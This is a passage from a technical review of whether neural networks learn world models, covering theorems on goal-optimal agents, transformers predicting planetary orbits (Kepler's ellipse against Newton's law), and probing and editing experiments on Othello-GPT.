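The same explanation makes the original theorem less surprising than its title suggests. Its test goals are in effect bets on *P*, and an agent that wins such bets at every threshold must have information about *P* in some form. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural. The goals are also more complicated than they sound. A goal with 25 attempts, written out as chains, joins about 34 million of them, one for each possible order of hits and misses. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two chains are enough. One such goal is to land in *s′* on three attempts in a row or miss it on eight in a row.

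Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states differently. They assume that the environment restarts from time to time, so an experimenter can recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly. Their procedure recovers a model of what the agent will observe.

### What a policy implies and what a network uses

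Someone who knows an agent's policy may be able to work out facts that the agent doesn't represent. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal account of Harwood and colleagues' results, describes a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. An observer who knows that the mouse always finds cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes, but the mouse may only have a habit of approaching yellow.

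A lookup table could pass Richens and colleagues' tests in a similar way. Their experimental environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of *s*, *a* and *s′*. With 25 thresholds for each combination, a table of first choices needs 50,000 entries, each naming an action. An experimenter could work out the transition probabilities from where the entries switch. But a probe would have no probability to read, because no entry contains one and answering a question takes only one lookup. Editing one entry would leave the others unchanged.

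The table covers only the goals in the proof. An agent of limited size could not store a table of every composite goal of depth 51, so to be good at all of them it would have to work out its answers from something smaller. The transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable, but the theorem does not limit the agent's size.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". They infer that the model must be present in a network's internal activity, because the policy is a function of that activity. But their procedure for extracting the model combines the answers to many separate questions. The activity behind any one answer might contain only the result of a single comparison, with the rest of the information spread through the weights.

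Results about memory come closer to showing what an agent must represent internally. Suppose two histories lead to the same observation, but an event then has a 75% chance of happening after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent with the same memory after both histories must bet the same way on the event each time, so it wins half the time on average, while the best policy wins 75% of the time. Nayebi proves in general that an agent with a low enough average failure rate can't have the same memory after two such histories.

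Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, any nearly optimal agent must arrive there with a different memory in each. For example, if a building's exit may be on the left or the right, the agent must remember which layout it is in. That takes a single bit, and nobody could decode the building's transition rule from it. Someone could decode the rule if the memory were also good enough to predict how well each action would serve an extra set of goals that test one-step predictions. Both papers therefore show that an agent must keep the distinctions its goals require, but neither shows that it must store them as a model it can run forwards.

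Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from interventions, such as those on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Richens and colleagues worry that this method is circular, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to edits already assumes that it has a causal model. The worry seems overstated, since an experimenter can observe whether the agent responds consistently without assuming that it will. More convincingly, they note that their own procedure can miss a model that probes would find, for example if the agent has learned the transition rule but plans badly.

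### From a table of transitions to a law

An agent could represent every transition probability without learning the rule behind them, just as a table of ten-bit strings is not the flip rule for parity. In a room of 100 × 100 squares where an agent can move in four directions, the table of transitions has 40,000 rows. All of them follow from the rule that each move shifts the agent one square unless a wall is in the way, and this short rule also covers larger rooms.

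Richens and colleagues' theorem cannot show whether an agent has learned the law that governs its environment or only a table of transition probabilities, because the procedure for recovering the agent's model estimates each transition separately. The theorem also applies to environments that have no compact law. The procedure worked in their test environment, which had no such law because its transition probabilities were randomly generated.

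The theorem also leaves out some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that a transition table generally isn't enough to determine which of two simultaneous facts depends on the other, such as a vehicle's fuel level and the reading on its fuel gauge. An agent needs to know this only if the vehicle changes, for example if someone breaks the gauge. Richens and Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. The 2024 result is closer to the idea of a governing regularity, but it too concerns what an agent must know, not how compactly the agent stores it.

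### Which agents meet the assumptions

Many agents trained by reward have only one objective, such as a high score in one game, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much the best policy for a single reward function reveals about its environment. If someone initially considers all transition rules equally likely, learning the best policy gives them exactly log₂(number of actions) bits for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas the full transition rule consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore perform one task perfectly while its policy reveals very little about the world.

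Agents that follow instructions are closer to what the theorem describes, but their abilities are uneven. This is the main criticism in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that for any suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can multiply along a chain. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible rate on each of 300 independent links achieves about 5% of the best possible rate on the whole chain. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth in advance, but their assumption becomes harder to meet at the depths where the theorem gives the most precise results.

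Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, an observer can accurately infer the transition's probability from its choices, however badly it does on other goals. They tried this in a maze with 625 squares, again using agents that planned with a learned model. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. A practical drawback is that the experimenter must already have a good estimate of the true probability. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour can mislead without such a check, because for goals on which an agent does badly, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

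*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent that can achieve the kinds of outcome that recur across many tasks must encode a predictive model of part of its world.

The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes environments with irreversible events. In Othello, discs never leave the board, and in Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so neither game meets the requirement unless restarting counts as part of the environment.

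The procedure also requires the experimenter to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues infer a model from a policy and a goal, reversing planning, which derives the policy from the other two. A choice between two bets reveals a probability only if the agent is trying to win. An agent with a different goal, as in goal misgeneralisation, might choose for reasons unrelated to *P*, and the recovered model would then be wrong.

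## The view that training conditions decide which law is learned, tested on planetary orbits

On the training-conditions view, changing a network's data, architecture or training objective can change which solution it learns. Experimenters can test this by changing one condition at a time. Planetary orbits suit such a test because a network could learn to predict the same orbit using either Kepler's laws or Newton's law of gravitation.

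### Two ways to predict the same orbit

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one of its two foci. If the sun is at (0, 0), every position (*x*, *y*) on the ellipse satisfies

*r* = *p* − *e*₁*x* − *e*₂*y*,

where *r* is the planet's distance from the sun, and *p*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are constants for that orbit. Three exact positions are enough to solve for the three constants. Kepler also found that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which determines how the planet's speed varies along the ellipse. To predict the next position, a forecaster works out the ellipse from past positions and moves the planet along it. The ellipse never changes, so old positions are as useful as recent ones.

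Newton's method doesn't need the ellipse. The sun pulls the planet towards it with an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass. Without this pull, the planet would repeat its last movement in every interval Δ*t*. The pull adds a small correction:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

Suppose that *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, and that the planet has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0).

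1. Its last movement was (0.020, 0.199). Repeating it would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199).
2. The planet is at distance 1, so its acceleration is 1 towards the sun, or (−1, 0). Multiplying by 0.2² = 0.04 gives a correction of (−0.040, 0).
3. The predicted next position is (0.980, 0.199).

The true orbit in this example is a circle of radius 1, on which the planet moves 0.2 radians per step. Kepler's method therefore gives (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), which also rounds to (0.980, 0.199). The Newtonian step is off by about 0.0001.

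Both methods have a transition rule, but Kepler's state is the shape of the orbit and the planet's place on it, while Newton's is the planet's position and velocity. If a second planet comes close, the path is no longer an exact ellipse and Kepler's method starts to fail. Newton's method still works once the forecaster adds the second planet's pull to the sun's.

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

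Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times as massive as our sun. They left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another. Half the records gave positions every week and half every six months.

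The researchers cut each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide. The network received each coordinate as the symbol for its bin, like a word in a language model's vocabulary, rather than as a number. The researchers trained this network, a transformer with 109 million weights, on 20 billion of these symbols to predict the next position.

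On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

A network could predict accurately with either method, so Vafa and colleagues examined what it would carry over to new tasks. In their inductive bias probe, they fine-tune the network (train it further) on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the state. In the orbit tasks, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Unlike this method, the probes described earlier read a network's internal activity.

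A few examples never determine the answers for all other inputs, so the network's inductive bias determines the rest. If that bias follows the state, two inputs with the same state should get the same answer after training on each task, even if the records leading up to them look different.

Let *m*_D(*x*) be the network's answer to input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. Vafa and colleagues define the extrapolative predictability of two inputs as

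*Î*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( *h*(*m*_D(*x*₁)), *m*_D(*x*₂) ) ].

The function *h* predicts the second answer from the first, ℓ measures its error, and E_D is the average over datasets. In the orbit test, *h* repeats the first answer and ℓ is the squared difference. If, after three different tasks, the network answers 2, 5 and 1 to one input and 2, 4 and 3 to another, the squared differences are 0, 1 and 4, and *Î* is −1.67. If the two inputs have the same state, *Î* should be 0.

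An oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, learns the same tasks and provides a reference value *I** for each pair. The final measure is the average *Î* among pairs whose *I** falls in a given range. If a network generalises like the oracle, a graph of average *Î* against *I** follows the diagonal.

For the orbits, the researchers used 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and every answer was a linear function of the state. The network's results were far from the diagonal. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. (They also applied the probe to Othello and to movement along a short line.)

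### Force predictions and five formulas

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded points. The network's predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that described the network's predicted force in terms of the true masses and distance. Symbolic regression is an automated search through formulas built from variables, constants and simple operations, which here were addition, multiplication, inversion, exponentials, sines and cosines. It repeatedly alters and combines candidate formulas, favoring those that fit well for their length.

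The correct formula is *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², up to a constant factor. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different results:

| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

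Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which would support the local-rules view. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, whose predictions did not change between them, so the differences arose in the search for formulas. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance, and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1. They are nearly constant compared with the true force, which falls by a factor of about 20,000 from the smallest simulated orbits to the largest, even if the masses stay the same. These results suggest that no short formula described the network's predictions, but they don't suggest that the network contained five laws.

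The search itself worked when the predictions were good. The researchers ran it on an oracle that received the true state and estimated each force from the two most similar training cases, and the search found the correct law in all five samples.

### The planet's missing mass

The oracle had an advantage, because it received the masses and the network did not. The force on a planet is *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ is the planet's mass and *m*₂ is the sun's. Dividing by *m*₁ gives the planet's acceleration, *Gm*₂/*r*², which doesn't depend on *m*₁. In these simulations the planets don't pull on one another and the sun barely moves, so two planets can follow practically the same path even if one is 10,000 times heavier. The sun's mass can be inferred from the positions, because it affects how fast the planets move, but a planet's own mass cannot, so even a network with a perfect model of gravity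 could not work out the full force from the positions alone.

Some of the tests avoid this problem. For our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit had length 1. Both masses then cancel, so the rescaled force depends only on the ratio of the planet's distance from the sun to its closest distance. The network had all the information it needed but still predicted poorly.

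In the test with formulas, the researchers gave the network two true forces for each orbit they tested it on. One is enough in principle, since a force of 4 units at 1 AU implies a force of 1 unit at 2 AU. But the network received these forces only as training examples, so it had to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits in its weights. The lack of information about mass could therefore explain some of the strange formulas.

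Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and recorded their positions relative to the shared centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to that centre, so the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the positions, and their sum from the orbit's size and period. The results were about as poor, and symbolic regression gave *m*₁/exp(*r*). This is the best evidence that the missing mass was not the main reason for the failure.

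### Whether fine-tuning hides what the network knew

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning damaged the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force. The probe's output correlated above 0.90 with the inverse-square force, even on systems outside the training range. With fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. They found that fine-tuning had changed the later layers, which dropped quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the three formulas above that contain a mass but no distance.

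Fine-tuning can also make the original network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks accurately estimated energy in a simulated supernova, even though the original networks had failed to learn the dynamics.

These results weaken the claim that the orbit network contained nothing like Newtonian force, but they do not refute Vafa and colleagues' finding about new tasks. A linear probe tests whether an observer can read the force from the network, whereas fine-tuning tests whether the network uses it when learning something new. Apparently, the force was readable but the network did not use it to learn new tasks.

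### Coordinates cut into 7,000 bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked to the training conditions for the cause of the failure. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied automata.) They began with the bins. Before training, the network represents each bin by its own list of 768 random numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

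They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its list of numbers with an R² of only about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, the typical error is then about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A circular orbit appeared in these numbers as four blurred clouds.

The researchers studied the problem in a simpler system, a point moving back and forth along a line. With *V* bins and *D* training positions, the quality of the map followed

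1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

With 10,000 training positions, this gives an R² of about 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.87 for 1,024. More data helped, but with 7,000 bins the benefit shrank as the data approached 100 million positions. Extending the lists of numbers beyond about eight entries hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, since the force depends on distance. This seems too strong, because the original network predicted positions very accurately and so must have been able to tell the bins apart. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the network may have stored the map in a form that a linear probe can't read. They do show that the bins made a simple map much harder to learn.

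Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as numbers instead of bins, and found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors accumulate. Its simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Bins limit this accumulation by rounding each prediction to a permitted value. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate errors. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

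### Two past positions or a hundred

These changes made the networks better at predicting orbits, but the networks still did not favour Newton's method. The decisive condition was the context length, which is the number of past positions the network is given. Newton's method needs only two, so Liu and colleagues compared networks given two positions with networks given up to a hundred.

They used simulated orbits with *GM* = 1 and a position every 0.2 time units, as in the worked example. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that describe the ellipse, which were the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun.

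| Past positions | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

An R² of 0.9 means a typical error of 32% of the quantity's spread, and an R² of 0.999 means 3%. As the context grew through intermediate lengths, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse became easier to read.

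This is good evidence for the training-conditions view, because the researchers changed the context length while keeping the kind of network, the data and the objective the same. The network given a hundred positions could still have applied Newton's method to the two most recent ones alone. Every training record covered at least one full orbit, which made the earlier positions useful too.

However, two positions are enough only because every simulated sun had the same mass. If *GM* were 2 in the worked example, the same two positions would lead to (0.940, 0.199) instead of (0.980, 0.199), and a network could not tell from those positions which would come next. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, so a network trained on their data would need at least three positions to work out the pull. Restricting the context to two positions therefore gives the network a hint about this dataset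 as well as about Newtonian mechanics.

### What a readable force proves

A probe might find the force even in a network that doesn't use it to make predictions. Rearranging the Newtonian step gives

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*².

In the worked example this is (−0.040, 0)/0.04, or (−1, 0). The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's activity contains the two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can therefore recover the direction and strength of the pull along each axis, however the network made the prediction. Liu and colleagues could also read the total strength of the force, which is better evidence because it is not a weighted sum of positions. A probe on an untrained network of the same design would show how much of this is due to training.

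Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a quantity can be readable from a network's activity even when the network makes little use of it in its predictions. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems. In a network trained on Kepler orbits, a linear probe could read the energy with an R² of 0.80. They then replaced the energy value in the network's activity with the value from another case. The resulting change in the predicted next state had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.02). When they trained a new output to report a quantity related to energy from the same activity, the correlation was 0.39.

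The second figure is expected, because they had trained the new output to find that information. A comparison between two separately trained networks supports the training-conditions view better. A probe could read the energy with an R² of 0.13 in a network trained to predict the next state of a simulated wave, and 0.99 in one trained on an energy-related target.

A network can ignore energy and still use Newton's method, because energy is not part of the Newtonian step. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the force, which is part of the step, by editing the encoded acceleration. If the network does use it, changing the acceleration in the worked example from (−1, 0) to (−2, 0) should move the predicted position from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not make such edits.

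*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) shows that such tests are feasible. It studied transformers that predict the motion of a weight on a spring with friction. A standard numerical method for this system multiplies the position and velocity by a table of four numbers, which depend on the spring and the friction. Probes found the quantities this method needs inside the transformers, and editing them changed the predictions as expected. The transformers learned a general method without built-in mechanics, although a spring is simpler than an orbit because its force is proportional to distance.

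This counts against the strongest version of the training-conditions view. *From Kepler to Newton* recommends certain biases and says in its conference abstract that "without them, it is impossible to learn" the underlying law. The spring results and the fact that the force was partly readable in networks with a hundred positions suggest that such biases make a law easier to learn but are not always necessary.

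### Whether the ellipse is a failure

The networks that learned the ellipse made better long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. In the Newtonian step, random errors of size σ in the two past positions produce an error of about 2.2σ in the next position, because the formula doubles the current position and subtracts the previous one. Fitting one ellipse to a hundred positions averages out most of the errors.

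The ellipse is a compact description that applies to every orbit in the data, not a collection of local rules. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that "world models are not unique" and that the ellipse is a valid one. People can predict where a ball will land without calculating forces, for example by extending its curved path.

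The ellipse does fall short as a governing regularity, because it fails in some cases where Newton's law still holds. Suppose a spacecraft on the circular orbit from the worked example briefly fires its engine at (1, 0) and speeds up by 10%. Its next position is about (0.980, 0.219). From these two positions, Newton's method correctly predicts the following one, near (0.92, 0.43). The old circle gives (0.92, 0.39). Fitting one ellipse to a hundred positions would also give the wrong answer, because most of those positions would come from before the engine fired.

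Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would generalise further in such cases. The planets in their data were between 0.1 and 3.6 distance units from the sun, and their probes do not show whether the learned force holds outside that range. A network could represent the right force throughout the range, as a table of accelerations would, and still be wrong at a distance of 10.

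The orbit data also gave Newton's law no advantage over the ellipse. In the calculation by Marty and colleagues described earlier, a complex rule replaces a simpler one if it saves enough bits on each example. When planets don't affect one another, the ellipse already predicts their positions exactly, so Newton's law saves no bits, and billions more examples of the same kind would not change that. If the simulated planets pulled on one another, the ellipse would leave small errors that Newton's law could remove. Liu similarly suggests that training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, would favour Newton's law.

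### Laws recovered with physics built in

An earlier system did recover Newton's law from planetary data, with much more help from its designers. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network has one component that takes the displacement between two bodies and a learned number for each body, and outputs a force. The rest of the calculation is fixed:

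1. The system applies the component to every pair of bodies, and gives the second body in each pair an equal and opposite force (Newton's third law).
2. It adds up the forces on each body.
3. It divides the total by the body's learned number to get an acceleration (Newton's second law), so this number plays the part of mass.

The input contains only relative positions, so the force can't depend on where the solar system is. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training, which made the network less likely to treat any direction as special.

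After training the system, the researchers applied symbolic regression to the component that computes the force. The program tested more than a hundred million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. Newton's law of gravitation scored best. It predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions began to drift after several months. When the researchers replaced the network component with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

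The masses could be recovered because real planets and moons pull on one another. The estimates were worst for bodies with little influence on the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Lemos and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration.

Lemos and colleagues built into their network the idea that forces act between pairs of bodies and cause accelerations, so it only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network would discover Newtonian mechanics unaided. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, had to learn everything from a list of symbols. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result depended on the assumptions they built in, and argue that no method can discover a theory without some.

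The choice of variables can also determine which law a search finds. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applied symbolic regression to the distance of Mars from the sun and its angle λ around it. One of the resulting formulas was approximately

*r* = (0.0274 sin λ + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.6639)^−1.0007.

With an exponent of exactly −1, the formula would be Kepler's ellipse. Its constants imply an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.093, the correct value for Mars. The formula contains no force because the search related a distance to an angle. Lemos and colleagues instead searched for a relation between forces, masses and displacements.

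Designers can also build in less specific assumptions. A Hamiltonian network outputs an energy for each position and momentum, and fixed equations turn the way this energy varies into motion. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026), these networks conserved both energy and angular momentum on Kepler orbits better than comparable plain networks, although the training objective did not include angular momentum. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) describes networks that learn quantities meant to stay constant along a path. On a typical path, these quantities varied by 2–12% of the observed motion.

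The effect of extra information also depends on whether the network can bypass it. In *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, Yang (2026) used Liu and colleagues' kind of transformer, with a hundred past positions, and gave it information from a second network designed to represent how the sun and planet interact. When using this information was optional, the transformer mostly ignored it. When Yang added it directly to the transformer's input, the force became easier to read relative to the ellipse, whose lead in average probe score shrank from 0.273 to 0.115.

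## Whether a readable Othello board shows that the rules were learned

Two compact laws fit the orbit data equally well, so a network that learned the ellipse had not necessarily failed. The board game Othello, by contrast, has only one set of rules, and anyone can check exactly what follows from them. Its state is also simple, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a black or a white disc. Researchers can therefore ask separately whether a network that predicts Othello moves represents the board and whether it works out the board with one general rule.

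### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of the board. With rows lettered and columns numbered, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. If black plays C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones and turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6.

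In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, or that C4 lies just below B4. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

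The researchers also trained a copy of the network on 20 million games in which black never opened with C5. Its error rate in testing was still 0.02%, so it can't have been looking up whole games. It could have been using local rules, though, since those could apply after any opening.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one. Non-linear probes, which had an extra layer, were almost always right on the trained network.

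A non-linear probe does some calculation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The poor results on the untrained network make this less likely. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, addressed the concern better by labelling the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's "yours". With these labels, a linear probe worked almost perfectly. The table gives accuracy in the best layer, with the first two rows from Li and colleagues and the third from Nanda and colleagues.

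| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 73% | 80% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 75% | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 37% | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. Converting between the two sets of labels is a two-bit parity problem, which a linear probe can't solve. A linear probe for black and white can therefore recognise empty squares but does little better than chance at telling black discs from white ones.

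The 37% in the last row is a weak baseline. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%, still far below 99.6%.

Using a separate probe for each of the 64 squares ignores any relation between neighbouring squares such as D4 and D5. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the directions these probes use share structure, so the network's representation of the board seems to be more organised than a list of 64 separate facts.

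### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by changing the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The layer after an edit tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

Suppose that black has opened with C5, so white can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If an edit then changes D5 from black to white, white's legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the network uses the board, its predictions should change from the first list of moves to the second.

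In 1,000 tests of this kind, the edited network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors (missing or illegal moves), compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions scored against the same edited boards. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The part of the network that turns a board into legal moves therefore works far outside the training conditions.

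Nanda and colleagues simplified the edit by adding a multiple of the probe's direction *w* to the activity *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength. This left 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, also checked for a second copy of the board. After they removed the directions their probes used, the accuracy of newly trained probes was 33%, down from 99.4% and equal to chance for three labels.

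So Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense of state. The board is readable, and the network uses it to choose moves.

The network probably uses other information besides the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about a square's neighbours may often be enough to identify them. The network still used the board at this stage, since edits to late positions left an average of only 0.112 errors.

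### One neuron's rule

Probes and edits do not show how the network works out the board from the moves. Someone applying the rules of Othello would update the board one move at a time, finding the trapped discs, flipping them, and using the new board for the next move. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped. Editing that information changed the predicted moves, though less reliably than editing the board did (0.49 errors, versus 1.69 without the edit). The network therefore represents changes to the board as well as the board itself, but it could calculate those changes in many ways.

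Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square stays filled once someone has played there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* explains that attention heads in the first layer carry information about which squares have been played from earlier moves to later ones. Working out who owns each disc is harder, and a 2024 reverse-engineering project concluded that Othello-GPT probably does it with many rules, each for a particular part of the board.

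*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note from that project, traces one of these rules to a single neuron in the second layer. The neuron's rule is:

*If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs".*

A4 is on the top edge, with B4, C4 and D4 below it in the same column. A disc played on A4 often traps discs in that column, which then belong to the player who just moved. But it may instead trap discs along the row or a diagonal, leaving the column unchanged.

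In 13 of the 50 games in the note, B4 and C4 did not both belong to that player after the move. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. According to the note, most of these cases are due to an earlier neuron, which blocks this one if nobody has played B4. In the other seven games, both squares were occupied, but at least one belonged to the other player. The neuron fired anyway and pushed the network towards the wrong answer, which later layers corrected.

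This is a local rule in the full sense, since it covers one part of the board and is usually but not always right. It is also one of several contributions, accounting for 20–25% of the network's shift towards "theirs" for C4 in the position that the note studies most closely. The note proposes that the network combines many similar rules, but leaves testing this to later work.

Other neurons detect legal moves once the board is available. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes one that raises the score for playing F2 when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine". Unlike the A4 neuron, it applies the rules of Othello exactly, but only to those three squares.

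### Finding rule neurons automatically

Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons systematically by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

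A finer test compared two patterns that can make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, this happened in 7.7% of positions where only that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where only the other pattern did. This tenfold difference fits the local-rules view, which predicts mostly separate mechanisms for different cases.

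However, the move's probability usually stayed above that level even in the targeted positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. More than half the neurons in the layer had no good tree. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that pass changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to the next. Their method would not find such circuits. Their results establish that local rules account for much, but not necessarily all, of how the model predicts moves.

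If the network combines imperfect rules, some positions should produce more errors than others. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. (The 0.01% error rate counts only the network's first choice.) By that stage, many discs have changed colour several times, and the network has had to track them all.

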